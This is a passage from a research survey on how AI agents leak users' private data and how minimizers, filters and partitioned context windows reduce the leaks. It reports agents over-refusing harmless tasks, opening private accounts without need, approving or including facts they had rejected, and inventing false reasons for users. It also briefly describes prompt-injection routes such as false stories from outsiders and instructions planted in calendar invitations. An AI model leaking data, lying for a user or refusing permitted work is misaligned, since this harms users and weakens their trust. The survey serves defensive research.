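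These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The reason the false stories failed does not depend on the model, but the minimizer's accuracy does. On the full set, the minimizer removed about 90% of the facts that did not belong in a task. It always removed social security numbers, medications and sexual orientation, but it removed the person's name only 63% of the time and their age only half the time. Similarly, models in the newer benchmarks withhold information that would look sensitive in any context but protect the rest less reliably.

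The minimizer also needed a precise description of the task. When the researchers described a task only by its domain, such as "recommendations", the share of inappropriate facts the minimizer removed fell from 89.6% to 56.9%. For film recommendations, the share fell from 94.3% to 34.8%. Filtering would probably be similarly weak if an orchestrator labeled a subtask "help with the trip".

### Two ways to get it wrong

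A minimizer can pass on an unnecessary fact or withhold a necessary one. An unnecessary fact may do no harm if every outsider is honest and the conversational model doesn't reveal it. But a malicious outsider can extract the fact, and nobody can take it back afterwards.

Withholding a needed fact usually does less harm, because the agent can ask for it later. But a task that needs several facts is more likely to be missing at least one. Suppose the filter lets each needed fact through with a probability of 88.7%, Gemini Ultra's score, and errors are independent. A task that needs five facts would then get all of them with a probability of 0.887⁵, or about 55%. Each test involved a request for only one fact, so the tests did not measure this.

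They also could not show what happens when nobody asks for the missing fact. If a clinic's form has an empty field for allergies, the agent can tell that something is missing. But if the minimizer withholds Ana's knee surgery from the hotel search, the agent may book a cheap room on the fourth floor of a building without a lift. The booking would go through without an error, and Ana would discover the problem only when she arrived.

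A developer can use the directive to shift the balance between the errors. Bagdasarian and colleagues found that a permissive directive raised both utility and the number of private facts exposed under attack, while one that allowed only minimal sharing lowered both. The right setting depends on the subtask. A strict directive is justified for a search of the open web, but probably not for an exchange with Ana's doctor.

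### Newer filters on a 2026 model

A more recent experiment with two filters that work quite differently, PrivacyChecker and Privasis, gives a better idea of the drawbacks of filtering with a strong model.

PrivacyChecker is a set of instructions that makes a model use the five parameters to list every flow of information its reply would involve, then judge each flow and briefly give a reason. The model then leaves out or blurs whatever it rejects. Wang, Yu and colleagues designed it in *Privacy in Action* (2025) after seeing a model recognize private information as sensitive 98% of the time but still leak it in 33.1% of cases. The model's written reasoning in those cases was about finishing the task and rarely mentioned privacy.

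In tests on 493 cases, PrivacyChecker reduced GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3%. GPT-4o's average helpfulness also fell, from 2.69 to 2.45 on a scale from 0 to 3. The leak rate of a weaker model, Qwen3-14B, nearly doubled, from 15.9% to 30.6%, when it had to judge silently instead of writing its judgements out.

Wang and colleagues also examined the 36 leaks that remained with another model, DeepSeek-R1. In 18 of them, the model had listed the flow but wrongly approved it. In 11, it had rejected the flow and then included the information anyway. In AirGapAgent, the conversational model cannot include a fact that the minimizer rejected, because it never receives that fact.

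In *Privasis*, Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained small models to remove details from a text or make them vaguer, as instructed, for example by changing "March 3rd" to "Early March". They trained the models using a dataset, also called Privasis, of 1.4 million invented private records. The models are small enough to run on the user's own device, so no outside provider has to receive the unedited text. The best model fully succeeded on 72.5% of ordinary test records, slightly more than OpenAI's o3. On a harder set, it succeeded on 12.4% and GPT-5 on 13.1%.

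Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tried both filters with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in *PiSAs*, a benchmark of workplace tasks in which colleagues share a system of agents. A single agent with access to everyone's information first wrote a summary of the facts relevant to a decision, such as which colleague should get a piece of work. The filter edited the summary, and the agent then used the edited version to decide. In every row below, the agent also had a strict instruction to protect privacy.

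| Filter | Inappropriate facts disclosed | Needed facts gathered | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 97.0% | 73.7% |
| Privasis, with a one-sentence instruction | 5.9% | 74.6% | 43.1% |
| Privasis, with rules for the type of task | 6.0% | 73.2% | 65.7% |
| Privasis, told exactly what to remove or blur | 2.1% | 74.1% | 36.1% |
| PrivacyChecker | 6.2% | 77.9% | 76.9% |

Both filters removed about three quarters of the inappropriate disclosures and lost roughly a fifth of the needed facts. PrivacyChecker had no detectable effect on the share of tasks solved, since the small difference was within the margin of error, but Privasis with a one-sentence instruction reduced that share to 43.1%. These comparisons are approximate because the filtered runs used only a sample of the benchmark's tasks.

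In one condition, Gupta and colleagues gave Privasis the benchmark's own answers about what to remove and what to blur. It still lost a quarter of the needed facts and solved only 36.1% of the tasks. Since those judgements were already correct, most of the damage probably came from the editing. A small model editing a dense summary can evidently delete useful details along with private ones in the same sentence, so better judgement alone would not repair this kind of filter.

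The strictness of the agent's own instructions also affected what it shared. Without any privacy instruction, the agent with PrivacyChecker kept 92.8% of the needed facts but disclosed 16.1% of the inappropriate ones. A developer who adds a filter can therefore relax the agent's instructions to recover missing facts, but the agent will also disclose more inappropriate ones.

Both filters acted on text the model had written after seeing everything, whereas AirGapAgent's minimizer acts on the vault before the conversational model sees any of it. The experiment involved no attackers, so it measured how well a filter corrects an honest agent's mistakes and did not test false stories. If an agent reads a malicious page before writing its summary, the page may influence the text that the filter has to judge.

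### Blurring, replacing and rewriting

Gupta and colleagues also sorted the unfiltered agent's disclosures by type. GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed only 0.2% of the personal facts that had no bearing on the task. It disclosed 42.9% of the facts that seemed relevant but should not have affected the decision, and 35.7% of the private details attached to a needed fact. In their example of an attached detail, a scheduler needs to know that an employee is unavailable from 10 to 11 but not that the reason is a medical appointment. A filter that can only keep or drop the whole calendar entry either leaks the reason or allows a double booking, so it must also be able to pass on the hours without the reason.

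This is called generalizing, and it is weaker when the other side asks a follow-up question. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models write replies on a user's behalf in 792 scenarios, such as asking a supervisor for time off to attend a job interview elsewhere. The model omitted the private fact, generalized it, or replaced it with a plausible false one. A simulated recipient then asked two rounds of ordinary follow-up questions, and another model tried to guess the private fact from the conversation.

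The follow-up questions raised the share of exact guesses by 11.8 percentage points when the model had generalized the fact, by 8.3 when it had omitted it, and by 3.9 when it had replaced it with another. Xiao and colleagues explain that a vague answer narrows the possibilities and signals that there is something to ask about. As the questions continued, the models' answers tended to move back towards the truth.

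The drift was possible because the models still had the true fact in their context windows. If a minimizer had given Ana's agent only "busy 10 to 11", the agent could not have revealed the medical appointment however often a colleague asked, though the colleague might still have guessed, since unexplained hour-long absences are often for medical appointments. So generalizing details before a subtask starts probably works better than instructing a model that has the full details to generalize them, although the study did not test this.

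Xiao and colleagues favour substitution because it kept 98.5% of the usefulness of an unprotected reply, compared with 86.6% for omission. They multiply privacy by usefulness to get an overall score, and substitution scored higher on average. But omission scored higher on privacy for all seven models, even after the follow-up questions.

The bigger problem with substitution is that the agent lies in the user's name. If Ana's agent tells her manager that she needs Thursday off for a plumber, she has to remember the false reason, and her manager may make decisions based on it. On a form for a landlord or an insurer, an invented answer could have legal consequences. Contextual integrity may entitle Ana to withhold the reason, but that doesn't mean her agent may invent one. The agent should at least get her explicit permission first, and omission seems the better default, even though it can be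 awkward.

An agent faces similar choices for every argument of a tool call. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) give the example of a user who asks about the weather near her oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the weather service the hospital's name and full address, although the service needs only the city. Across 20 everyday requests, three models included unnecessary private data in 81% to 88% of their tool calls. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced this to 36% to 76%, depending on the model.

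ToolMinimize is a program that intercepts each call before it leaves. It finds the private data, checks the tool's published description to see which fields the tool requires, and then rewrites the call. It can remove a field, generalize it, substitute a dummy value, or shorten it, for instance by rounding map coordinates. It also gives each call a privacy cost:

cost = Σ (sensitivity × exposure × necessity)

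The sum includes every private item the program finds. Sensitivity ranges from 1 to 4, and exposure ranges from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company without a data agreement. The necessity term is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it doesn't. In the weather request, the hospital's name adds 4, and the street address and postcode add 3 each, for a total of 10. The total drops to 0 once the program has changed the location to "New York, NY".

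On 307 calls from three models, the rewriting reduced the cost by 81.2% to 92.0% and typically took less than two milliseconds. An optional step, in which a language model checks free text such as an email body, takes about 800 milliseconds per call. The true reductions are smaller, because these figures cover only the data that the program detected, and its basic version found only 43.5% of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers.

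All of the rewritten calls were formally valid, but a valid call can still fail to do what the user needs. When Li and Xu ran 20 complete tasks against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map requests that failed because the program had removed an address the map service needed. Dummy values can cause similar failures. A hotel will accept a booking with a made-up email address, but Ana will never receive the confirmation.

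Li and Xu argue that rewriting is much better than blocking. In their comparison, a version of PrivacyChecker that blocked any call carrying highly sensitive data to an outside company left only 3% of the tasks workable, while ToolMinimize left all of them formally workable. The result shows the risk of blocking whole calls, but it isn't a fair test of PrivacyChecker, which Wang and colleagues designed to leave out or blur individual facts and let the rest of the reply through.

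Rewriting mostly guards what leaves a subtask, but it can also filter what a subtask receives, because an orchestrator's instructions to a subagent are a message that a program can intercept. In 15 scenarios where one agent handed work to another, ToolMinimize reduced the measured cost from 12.60 to zero. It has an advantage over the Privasis editor in such cases because it can use a tool's description to identify which fields matter, while free text has no such description.

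### Fetching a fact only when it is needed

A developer can start the subtask with very little information and let it fetch a fact when it needs one, instead of relying on a minimizer's predictions. Ana's booking agent would then look up her passport number only if the hotel's form had a field for it.

The choice of source therefore matters, and agents often choose badly. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 55 tasks that each lacked one fact. In one task, the agent has to book a ride from an airport and knows the flight number but not the terminal. It can ask the user, check a public flight-tracking page, or open the user's private travel account. All three give the same answer, but the travel account also contains passport and payment details.

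The models opened the private source in 30% of successful runs on average, although they never needed to. The rate ranged from 10% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 45% for Google's Gemma 4. When the user was unavailable, the average rose to 45%. The rate for gpt-oss-120b rose to 42%, since it had been low only because the model asked the user instead. Telling the models that a request was urgent made no difference.

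On average, the models opened a private account without need in 30.0% of runs. An instruction to protect privacy and prefer the least intrusive source lowered this only to 28.9%, while labels marking each source as minimally, slightly or extremely intrusive lowered it to 22.7%. The instruction and labels together lowered it to about 15%, so the models apparently needed both information about which sources were intrusive and an instruction to prefer less intrusive ones. Because unneeded access still occurred with both, a developer who can block the private source whenever a public one exists should do that instead of relying on labels.

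Public sources also carry some risk. Looking up a flight sends its number to the tracking site, and searching for a rare disease can reveal more than opening a medical record on the user's own machine. Biéchy and colleagues ranked sources by intrusiveness in advance, always treating the user as the least intrusive source. They acknowledge that this may not hold when the agent asks the user for a photo or a voice recording.

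Fetching on demand also loses part of AirGapAgent's protection. An outsider in contact with a subtask can invent a reason for it to fetch something. The hotel's claim about French law, for example, could lead the agent to look for the surgeon's message. To keep the protection, the minimizer could decide at the start, based on the task alone, which facts the subtask may fetch. An ordinary program would let the agent retrieve those facts when it needed them and refuse everything else. That program should also return only the terminal from the travel account, not the passport details.

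### When to ask the user

Bagdasarian and colleagues propose asking the user when a request calls for a fact outside the reduced set. For example, a doctor's office might ask a reasonable question that the task description did not anticipate. The user decides whether the request is legitimate. Each approval adds one fact to what the directive allows, and the conversational model can then answer. The researchers did not test this proposal.

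Withholding a needed fact is the less serious of the minimizer's two errors, and escalation repairs it if someone notices that the fact is missing. A developer can then use a strict minimizer, because a withheld fact leads to a question rather than a failed task. Escalation also suits contested cases such as Ana's knee.

By the earlier calculation, about 45% of five-fact tasks would be missing at least one fact, so the questions would interrupt Ana on nearly every other errand. People who face constant requests for permission tend to approve them without reading, which makes the requests useless as protection. None of these studies measured the burden on users. Biéchy and colleagues, whose least intrusive option was always to ask the user, leave the frequency and inconvenience of asking to future work.

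An attacker can exploit escalation too. Bagdasarian and colleagues compare false stories to phishing, which fools many people, and escalation can put such a story in front of a user who is in a hurry. The agent could reduce this risk by showing Ana who is asking, which fact they want and what task she set, in a fixed format and without the outsider's explanation. "The hotel in Lyon wants to know about recent operations" looks much more suspicious without two paragraphs about French law before it.

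Several measures could reduce the number of questions. The agent can collect the facts it is unsure about sharing and ask about them together before the subtask starts, which also keeps outsiders from influencing the questions. It can remember an answer for the same kind of recipient and purpose, so that Ana decides only once whether hotels may know about her knee. It can also skip the question when a less specific version of the fact is enough, for example by requesting a room near the lift without giving a reason.

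Ana will sometimes be unable to answer a question because she is asleep or on a plane. The PrivacySkills results suggest that many models would then look in her private accounts. If the fact needs her approval, the program around the model should block access to those accounts until she answers, even if the hotel room is no longer available by then.

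## What a browsing subtask should see

A subtask that browses the open web should see the question it has to answer and any condition that changes which answers are acceptable, but nothing that identifies the user. Suppose Ana, on her work trip to Lyon, asks her agent for a physiotherapist near the hotel. The search needs a profession, a district and perhaps a language, but not her name, her employer or the surgeon's message. It should run in a browser that isn't signed in to any of her accounts. Her name and phone number should go to a later subtask that sees only one clinic's booking form.

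A search of the open web involves the search engine, the sites, the model's provider, and the advertising and analytics companies whose code runs on those sites. Few facts about Ana may properly flow to all of them, and the agent can disclose facts to them even without typing anything.

### How browsing discloses information

A browsing agent can disclose personal information through its clicks, which are easier to overlook than search queries and form fields. *SPILLAGE* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents shopping for glucose test strips for a diabetic woman who has recently divorced. One agent types "glucose test strips for recently divorced women" into the search box. The other types only the product's name but clicks a filter for divorce party supplies. The shop can learn about the divorce from either agent, but a program that inspected only typed text would miss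 the second disclosure.

A pattern of navigation can also reveal something that no single click does. An agent that keeps choosing the "Premium" and "Highest Price" filters shows that its user likes expensive brands. Roh and colleagues call a disclosure explicit if it appears in the words typed or clicked, and implicit if an observer has to infer it. A developer can catch many explicit disclosures by matching words, but catching implicit ones requires judging what an observer could infer.

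Roh and colleagues cite work by Jeong and others showing that someone watching only the network can infer a user's traits, such as health conditions or political orientation, from the order and timing of the sites an agent visits. They also cite Ukani and others, who found that agent software may switch off or misconfigure a browser's own protections, such as tracker blocking. Removing private facts from the agent's context window fixes neither problem.

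A minimizer is much less effective when the browser is logged in to the user's accounts. If the agent searches for a physiotherapist while signed in to Ana's search engine account, the search engine saves the query in her history under her name, even though the subtask was never given it. While signed in, the agent can also open anything in the account.

The last channel runs to the model's provider. At each step, the program around the model sends the provider a screenshot or text description of the current page, which can include a notification or another open tab unrelated to the task.

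### What agents disclosed on Amazon and eBay

Roh and colleagues measured the first few channels by giving agents 180 shopping tasks, half on Amazon and half on eBay. Each task came with the attributes of an invented shopper. The researchers sorted these by hand into relevant and irrelevant, then worked them into a chat, a forwarded email or a plain request. Two open-source agent frameworks, Browser-Use and AutoGen, ran every task with three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini), for a total of 1,080 runs. The sites were live, and nobody was attacking the agents. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, then checked each step for disclosures of irrelevant attributes.

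The agents disclosed irrelevant attributes in every configuration. Roh and colleagues report about five times as many disclosures through clicks and other navigation as through typed text. That ratio comes from one setup, GPT-4o in Browser-Use on Amazon, which had 905 explicit disclosures through navigation and 182 through text. On eBay, the same agent made more explicit disclosures through text (58) than through navigation (28). Explicit disclosures across all twelve combinations of site, framework and model total 3,306 through navigation and 949 through text, a ratio of about 3.5.

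Implicit disclosures narrow the gap further because they mostly occurred in text. GPT-4o in Browser-Use on Amazon made 325 implicit disclosures in what it typed and 45 in how it navigated. Including these brings the totals to 950 disclosures through navigation and 507 through text, a ratio of less than two to one. Clicks are clearly a major channel, but "five times" isn't a reliable estimate for other agents or sites.

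What the agents disclosed also matters. In one explicit disclosure, an agent clicked on a "Bluetooth-enabled sync strip for iPhone" after the shopper had said she wanted strips that sync with her phone. The researchers had labelled that wish irrelevant, presumably because her final request was for cheap strips that work with standard meters. But she did ask for it, and might have been annoyed if the agent had ignored her. In the sample queries that Roh and colleagues compare, the models mostly left out unneeded health details and included lifestyle preferences.

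Preferences can also reveal private information. GPT-4o sometimes inferred a preference for pregnancy-related products from gestational diabetes, and a shop that sees an agent browsing those products can guess that the user is pregnant.

The counts may also be somewhat high. GPT-4o mini was given the agent's notes to itself and its next goal as well as its actions. Shops can't see the notes or the goal, so some of the disclosures it flagged may never have reached anyone.

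Roh and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to be careful and not use irrelevant information. The disclosure rate rose from 58.9% to 86.0%. They suggest that the warning drew the model's attention to the irrelevant facts and led to longer runs, with more opportunities to disclose them. If the rate is disclosures divided by actions, as elsewhere in the study, longer runs can't be the whole explanation.

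This result is striking, but it is weak evidence because it comes from 13 invented shoppers, one model and one site. The warning was also vague, since it didn't identify the irrelevant facts or who shouldn't receive them. Goel and Gurevych got much better results with newer models and a prompt that made the agent name the recipient and the norms first. A vague warning might backfire, so any warning needs testing on the agent that will use it.

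### What hiding facts costs in completed tasks

Removing the irrelevant facts before the agent started worked better. Roh and colleagues report that it improved task success as well as privacy, with gains of up to 17.9 percentage points and an overall rise from 73.4% to 99.4% for Browser-Use. If that held generally, showing a subtask only what it needs would not reduce task success.

The two figures are inconsistent. The detailed results for Browser-Use show gains of 17.9, 7.1 and 10.7 points for the three styles of request on Amazon, and of 6.7, 6.7 and −3.3 points on eBay. The average gain is 7.6 points, from a starting level of about 91.8%. Those starting levels exactly match the study's separate results for o4-mini, while 73.4% is close to its 74.2% for GPT-4o. The overall figure may therefore compare one model without the filter to another with it. Judging by the percentages, each combination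 of site and request style probably had about 28 to 30 tasks, so the largest gain would be five tasks. With AutoGen, the average gain was only about one point.

The study's measure of success is also a weakness, because in Browser-Use the agent itself reports whether it has succeeded. An agent that was not told about Bluetooth, sleek packaging or subscription delivery has fewer requirements to meet before it reports success. Some of the gain may therefore come from an easier task rather than from a less distracted agent.

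*AGENTDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a firmer measure of success, with a program that checked the site after each task to see whether the agent had done the job. Its 246 tasks ran on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and the software platform GitLab. Each task came with a chat, an email or a note that mixed what the agent needed with private facts it didn't. In one, the user asks the agent to comment on a proposed code change using a conversation that also mentions someone's upcoming absence. GPT-4o checked each action for private facts. The figures below are for GPT-4o as the agent, reading pages as text.

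| Defence | Tasks completed | Tasks without a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 64.6% |
| A model filters the user's data first | 39.0% | 84.1% |
| A model checks the agent's output | 37.4% | 84.6% |
| Privacy instructions with worked examples | 39.8% | 91.9% |

Here the filter lowered task success by 4.5 points, or about 11 tasks. When the agent could also see screenshots, the drop was 2.8 points. The instructions with examples protected privacy better than the filter did and lowered task success by about as much, partly because the agent sometimes refused harmless jobs such as commenting on a post.

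The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Roh and colleagues removed facts already labelled irrelevant and checked the result by hand, so their experiment shows what an almost perfect filter would do. The filter in AgentDAM had to infer what the task required, as a real minimizer must. Removing clutter probably does no harm and may help a little, but a filter that has to infer what is relevant will sometimes remove something useful. Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less easily distracted by clutter and so benefit less from its removal.

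AgentDAM's results also vary greatly by type of task. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only 1 of the 26 that involved finding a product and adding it to a wish list. Wish-list tasks consist of searching and clicking, much like the tasks on Amazon and eBay, where agents constantly disclosed something. The wish-list tasks probably showed fewer leaks because AgentDAM counted facts such as prescriptions and card numbers, but not tastes in products. Shopping agents seem to reveal their users' tastes much more readily than their secrets. Secrets come out in long pieces of writing, so a subtask that writes a post or a message shouldn't share a context window with private material it doesn't need.

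### What the remote model sees of the page

A subtask can pick up private facts from the screen even when its instructions contain none. Many agents read a page as an accessibility tree, a structured list of its buttons, fields and text designed for assistive software such as screen readers. The agent normally sends the whole tree to the model's provider. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a filter that runs on the user's device and edits the tree before the agent sends it.

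Minim gives every element on the page two scores from 0 to 10. The sensitivity score, *s*, measures how risky the element would be to disclose regardless of the task. A "Search" button scores 1 or so, and a login code scores 9 or 10. The necessity score, *n*, measures how much the current task needs the element. A fixed rule then decides:

- if *n* is below 1, remove the element;
- if *n* is at least 1 and *s* is at least 5, keep the element but replace its sensitive content with a placeholder;
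- if *n* is at least 1 and *s* is below 5, keep it unchanged.

If the user has asked for help replying to an email and a notification shows a login code, Minim removes the code because it is highly sensitive and not needed for the task. If the task is to log in, the code is needed, so Minim replaces it with a placeholder.

Yu and colleagues trained the model that predicts these scores to be especially careful about sensitive elements that the task doesn't need. During training, they multiplied each error in the necessity score by

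1 + λ × (*s*/10) × (1 − *n*/10)

With λ set to 1, an error about an unneeded login code (*s* = 10, *n* = 0) counts twice as much as an error about an unneeded decoration (*s* = 0, *n* = 0).

The researchers tested Minim on 662 pairs of a page and a task, after adding invented codes, password prompts and private messages to the pages. The filter kept about 12% of the elements and disclosed 10.1% of the unneeded sensitive material in the full pages, weighted by sensitivity and length. A version that used only necessity scores and kept the top fifth of elements disclosed 20.3%. When the researchers prompted seven general-purpose language models to do the scoring, the models disclosed between 19.4% and 31.2%, with the largest disclosing the most. Minim did worst on forum pages, where it is often unclear whether a user's remark is public discussion or personal information.

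In exchange, Minim lost about 5% of the elements critical to the task, and about 0.7% of the critical buttons, links and fields. Even the smaller loss could matter in a long task, which may depend on many such controls. If a task needs 20 of them and losses are independent, about 13% of tasks would be missing at least one. Yu and colleagues didn't run any agents through complete tasks, so it is unknown whether an agent could find another route. They also don't report how much delay the filter adds to each step.

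Another weakness of their measure of what survives is that it counts an element as preserved even if a placeholder has replaced its content. A model can't type in a login code if it sees only a placeholder. The task can still succeed if a program on the device holds the real code and enters it where the model points. This arrangement would work well for many facts. Ana's agent could tell the browser to put "phone number" in the third field, and the provider would never receive the number.

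Minim assumes an honest but curious provider. Its experiments included no malicious pages and didn't measure what a provider could piece together from many edited pages in a row.

### What current browser agents do

Commercial browser agents differ widely in how much they disclose. Roh and colleagues, some of whom work at the browser company Brave, tested three on ten shopping prompts full of personal details. Brave's agent and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas typed short queries such as "glucose test strips bulk", and the researchers saw neither disclose irrelevant facts. Perplexity's Comet pasted large parts of the user's conversation into search boxes.

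This was a small manual comparison, and one of the two winners was the researchers' own product. It is also old, since Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* dates the evaluation to September 2025 and Atlas no longer exists. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that Atlas would close on 9 August 2026 and that its browsing features would move into the ChatGPT desktop app.

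Atlas's logged-out mode came close to what a browsing subtask needs. The agent worked without the user's existing cookies or logins, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. The desktop app's browser keeps some of this separation. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that it doesn't use the person's Chrome profile, though the user can sign in to sites within it. With the Chrome extension, the agent can draw on relevant saved memories if the memory setting is on, according to OpenAI. A third option, the cloud browser, keeps login cookies until the user clears them, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports.

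Google's equivalent, auto browse, instead starts with access to every site the user is signed in to, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. The agent also reviews the user's preferences and previously shared details to personalize results. It may use data from connected apps such as Google Workspace, and it may share personal information with sites it chooses itself. Google's Gemini Spark agent can also use a separate remote browser, where the task stops if a site requires a login.

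All three companies limit which sites an agent may use. Chrome gives each task one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also act, according to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*. SecurityWeek reports that Chrome also checks whether each new site is relevant before the agent goes there. ChatGPT's built-in browser asks before it uses a new site unless the user has chosen a looser setting. Claude in Chrome has permissions for individual sites and may block some categories by default, including banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting*. Health sites aren't on that list, but Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends against using the agent on pages with regulated data.

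Asking the user to confirm before the agent enters data is the control that bears most directly on disclosure. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists entering potentially sensitive information among the actions that need the user's explicit permission in every mode. It also describes a mode, "Skip all approvals", in which Claude doesn't pause to ask, which seems to contradict this. Google aims to ask before the agent submits a form, schedules an event or opens a site with highly sensitive health or financial data. 9to5Google quotes Google as saying that the browser checks a fixed list for some of those sites, so the decision to ask doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Chrome's password manager handles sign-in, so the model has no direct access to stored passwords.

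These protections are sensible, but most of them come too late for Ana's errand or control the wrong thing. An agent that asks before submitting the form has already searched, clicked and opened a dozen pages. Permission to visit a clinic's site doesn't determine which facts the agent may take there. Claude's manual mode does stop before individual actions, including clicks, but then Ana has to approve every step of a search she wanted to delegate. None of these companies documents a control that selects the few facts a browsing subtask should start with.

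W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), the draft minutes of a session at the web standards body, records one participant's suggestion that the user grant access to an account at the start, for one task or one step of it, with everything else logged out. Another participant called confirmation fatigue the biggest problem with keeping a human in the loop. These were individual remarks, not W3C policy, but the first describes a good default for a subtask.

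### A physiotherapist near the hotel

Ana's full request is to find a physiotherapist near her hotel in Lyon, book a session during her stay and put it in her calendar. Her agent could divide this into four subtasks. The table shows what each subtask should see of ten facts the agent has stored, assuming Ana has agreed to mention her knee.

| Stored fact | Web search | Calendar reading | Booking form | Calendar entry | Reason |
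|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and phone number | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | Hidden | Only the clinic has to know who is coming |
| Hotel's address | Generalized: the district | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | A district is enough to find clinics, and the address shows where she sleeps |
| Dates of the stay | Hidden | Visible | Hidden | Hidden | They set the range of days to check; the clinic needs only the time of the session |
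| Meetings during the stay | Hidden | Generalized: busy hours | Generalized: a few free slots | Hidden | It matters when she is free, but not whom she is meeting |
| Knee surgery six weeks ago | Generalized: "knee rehabilitation" | Hidden | Generalized: "knee rehabilitation" | Hidden | It affects which clinic is suitable; the details can wait for the session |
| Painkillers | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | The physiotherapist can ask her in person |
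| Speaks little French | Visible | Hidden | Visible | Hidden | It changes which clinics suit her and reveals little |
| Health insurance number | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | She can show it at the clinic; if the form insists, the agent should ask her |
| Employer | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | The treatment is a private matter |
| Quarrel with her sister | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | It has no bearing on the request, and it is her sister's business too |

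The search loses a little precision, because a district in Lyon can take a long time to walk across. To recover it without disclosing anything more, the agent can have an ordinary program on Ana's device use the hotel's address to sort the returned clinics by distance.

Calendar reading carries a risk even though it looks like the safest of the four subtasks, because anyone can send Ana an invitation with instructions planted in its description. The subtask hardly needs a language model, since a program can work out her free hours from the start and end times alone, without any model reading the invitations.

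The errand also creates two facts that aren't in the table, the clinic's name and the time of the session. The calendar entry needs the time and an address. But if colleagues can see Ana's work calendar, an entry titled "Physiotherapist" would reveal her treatment. "Appointment" is a better title, and the agent can mark the entry as private.

Finally, the search and the booking should run in separate browser sessions. If they share cookies, a tracking company with code on both the search pages and the clinic's site may be able to connect what the agent looked at with the name it typed into the form. Separate sessions remove the easiest way to make that connection, though they don't make Ana anonymous, since both may still come from the same network address.

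### When the search needs the sensitive fact

Ana's knee is a mild case, because searching for "knee rehabilitation" reveals little and works nearly as well as giving the full story. Sometimes the search itself has to include the sensitive fact. In Roh and colleagues' comparison, one user asked for a therapist who is LGBTQ+ affirming, specializes in childhood sexual abuse and accepts insurance. Comet pasted the user's whole forwarded email into the directory's search page, including a full name, a medication, an employer and a father's time in prison. None of those four details helps to find a therapist, and a minimizer should have removed them all.

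A browsing subtask looking for a therapist needs to know that the user wants a trauma specialist, because otherwise the search returns a long list of people who may be unable to help. Roh and colleagues count this need as relevant to the task and the user's history of abuse as irrelevant, but anyone who sees the agent search for a trauma specialist can guess the history. Searching only for a "therapist" would protect the user's privacy but probably wouldn't find them the right help.

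An agent could keep the user's criteria from a therapist directory by splitting the search into two subtasks. The first would request every trauma therapist in the city and save their profiles. The second, which has the user's real criteria but no web access, would pick from them. The directory's operator would then learn only that someone wants a trauma therapist. This takes more page visits and more model time, and it fails if the directory shows only the first few dozen results. The model's provider still receives the criteria unless the second subtask uses a model on the user's device.

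If the directory is too large for that, the agent can search it with filters from a logged-out session, with no name or email address in the subtask's context window. The directory then receives a sensitive query with no obvious person attached. This improves on Comet's behaviour, but cookies, a network address or a contact form run by the directory may still connect the query to someone. It would be safer for the agent to contact the therapist through the therapist's own phone number or address. The therapist is a proper recipient for the history, and the user can decide how much of it to share before a first meeting.

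The user should choose between these two methods, because the narrower search gives a better list but reveals more. The agent can ask before searching and show the exact words and filters it intends to use. If the user doesn't answer, the agent should begin with the broad search, because it can narrow the search later but can't take back a query it has already sent.

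## Giving each subagent its own context window

Ana's web search and her booking form can receive different facts only if they run in different context windows. Context partitioning means dividing information among several windows so that no single one holds everything. Developers already separate windows when they hand work to subagents, but usually for other reasons. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, presents the main benefit as keeping the orchestrator's window small while each subagent handles the details of its own job.

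### Dividing an errand step by step

When Ana asks for a physiotherapist near her hotel, the main agent splits her request into subtasks and a minimizer picks the facts for each. The program around the models then opens a new context window for the search. This window contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the permitted tools and a message from the main agent delegating the work.

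That message is normally written in plain language, so its format doesn't keep private facts out. Developers also have good reasons to make it long. Anthropic's 2025 engineering report, *How we built our multi-agent research system*, describes how short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage" led one subagent to study the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, adds success criteria and a point at which to stop and report uncertainty.

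Neither list covers who can see the message, which is what matters for privacy. But a message can describe the task in detail without revealing much about the person. "List ten physiotherapists in this district who offer knee rehabilitation and speak English, with their addresses and opening hours" is precise enough to prevent most misunderstandings, and it doesn't mention Ana, her surgeon or the conference.

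*LCM* (2026), a system for managing long records, requires any subagent that delegates work to describe both what it is handing over and what it is keeping. This is meant to stop agents from delegating the same job forever, since each handover has to be smaller than the last. A privacy rule could likewise require agents to pass on fewer facts as they hand over less work.

If the search needs something the message left out, it should request it from a program that releases only the facts the minimizer approved at the start, not from the main agent, which holds everything.

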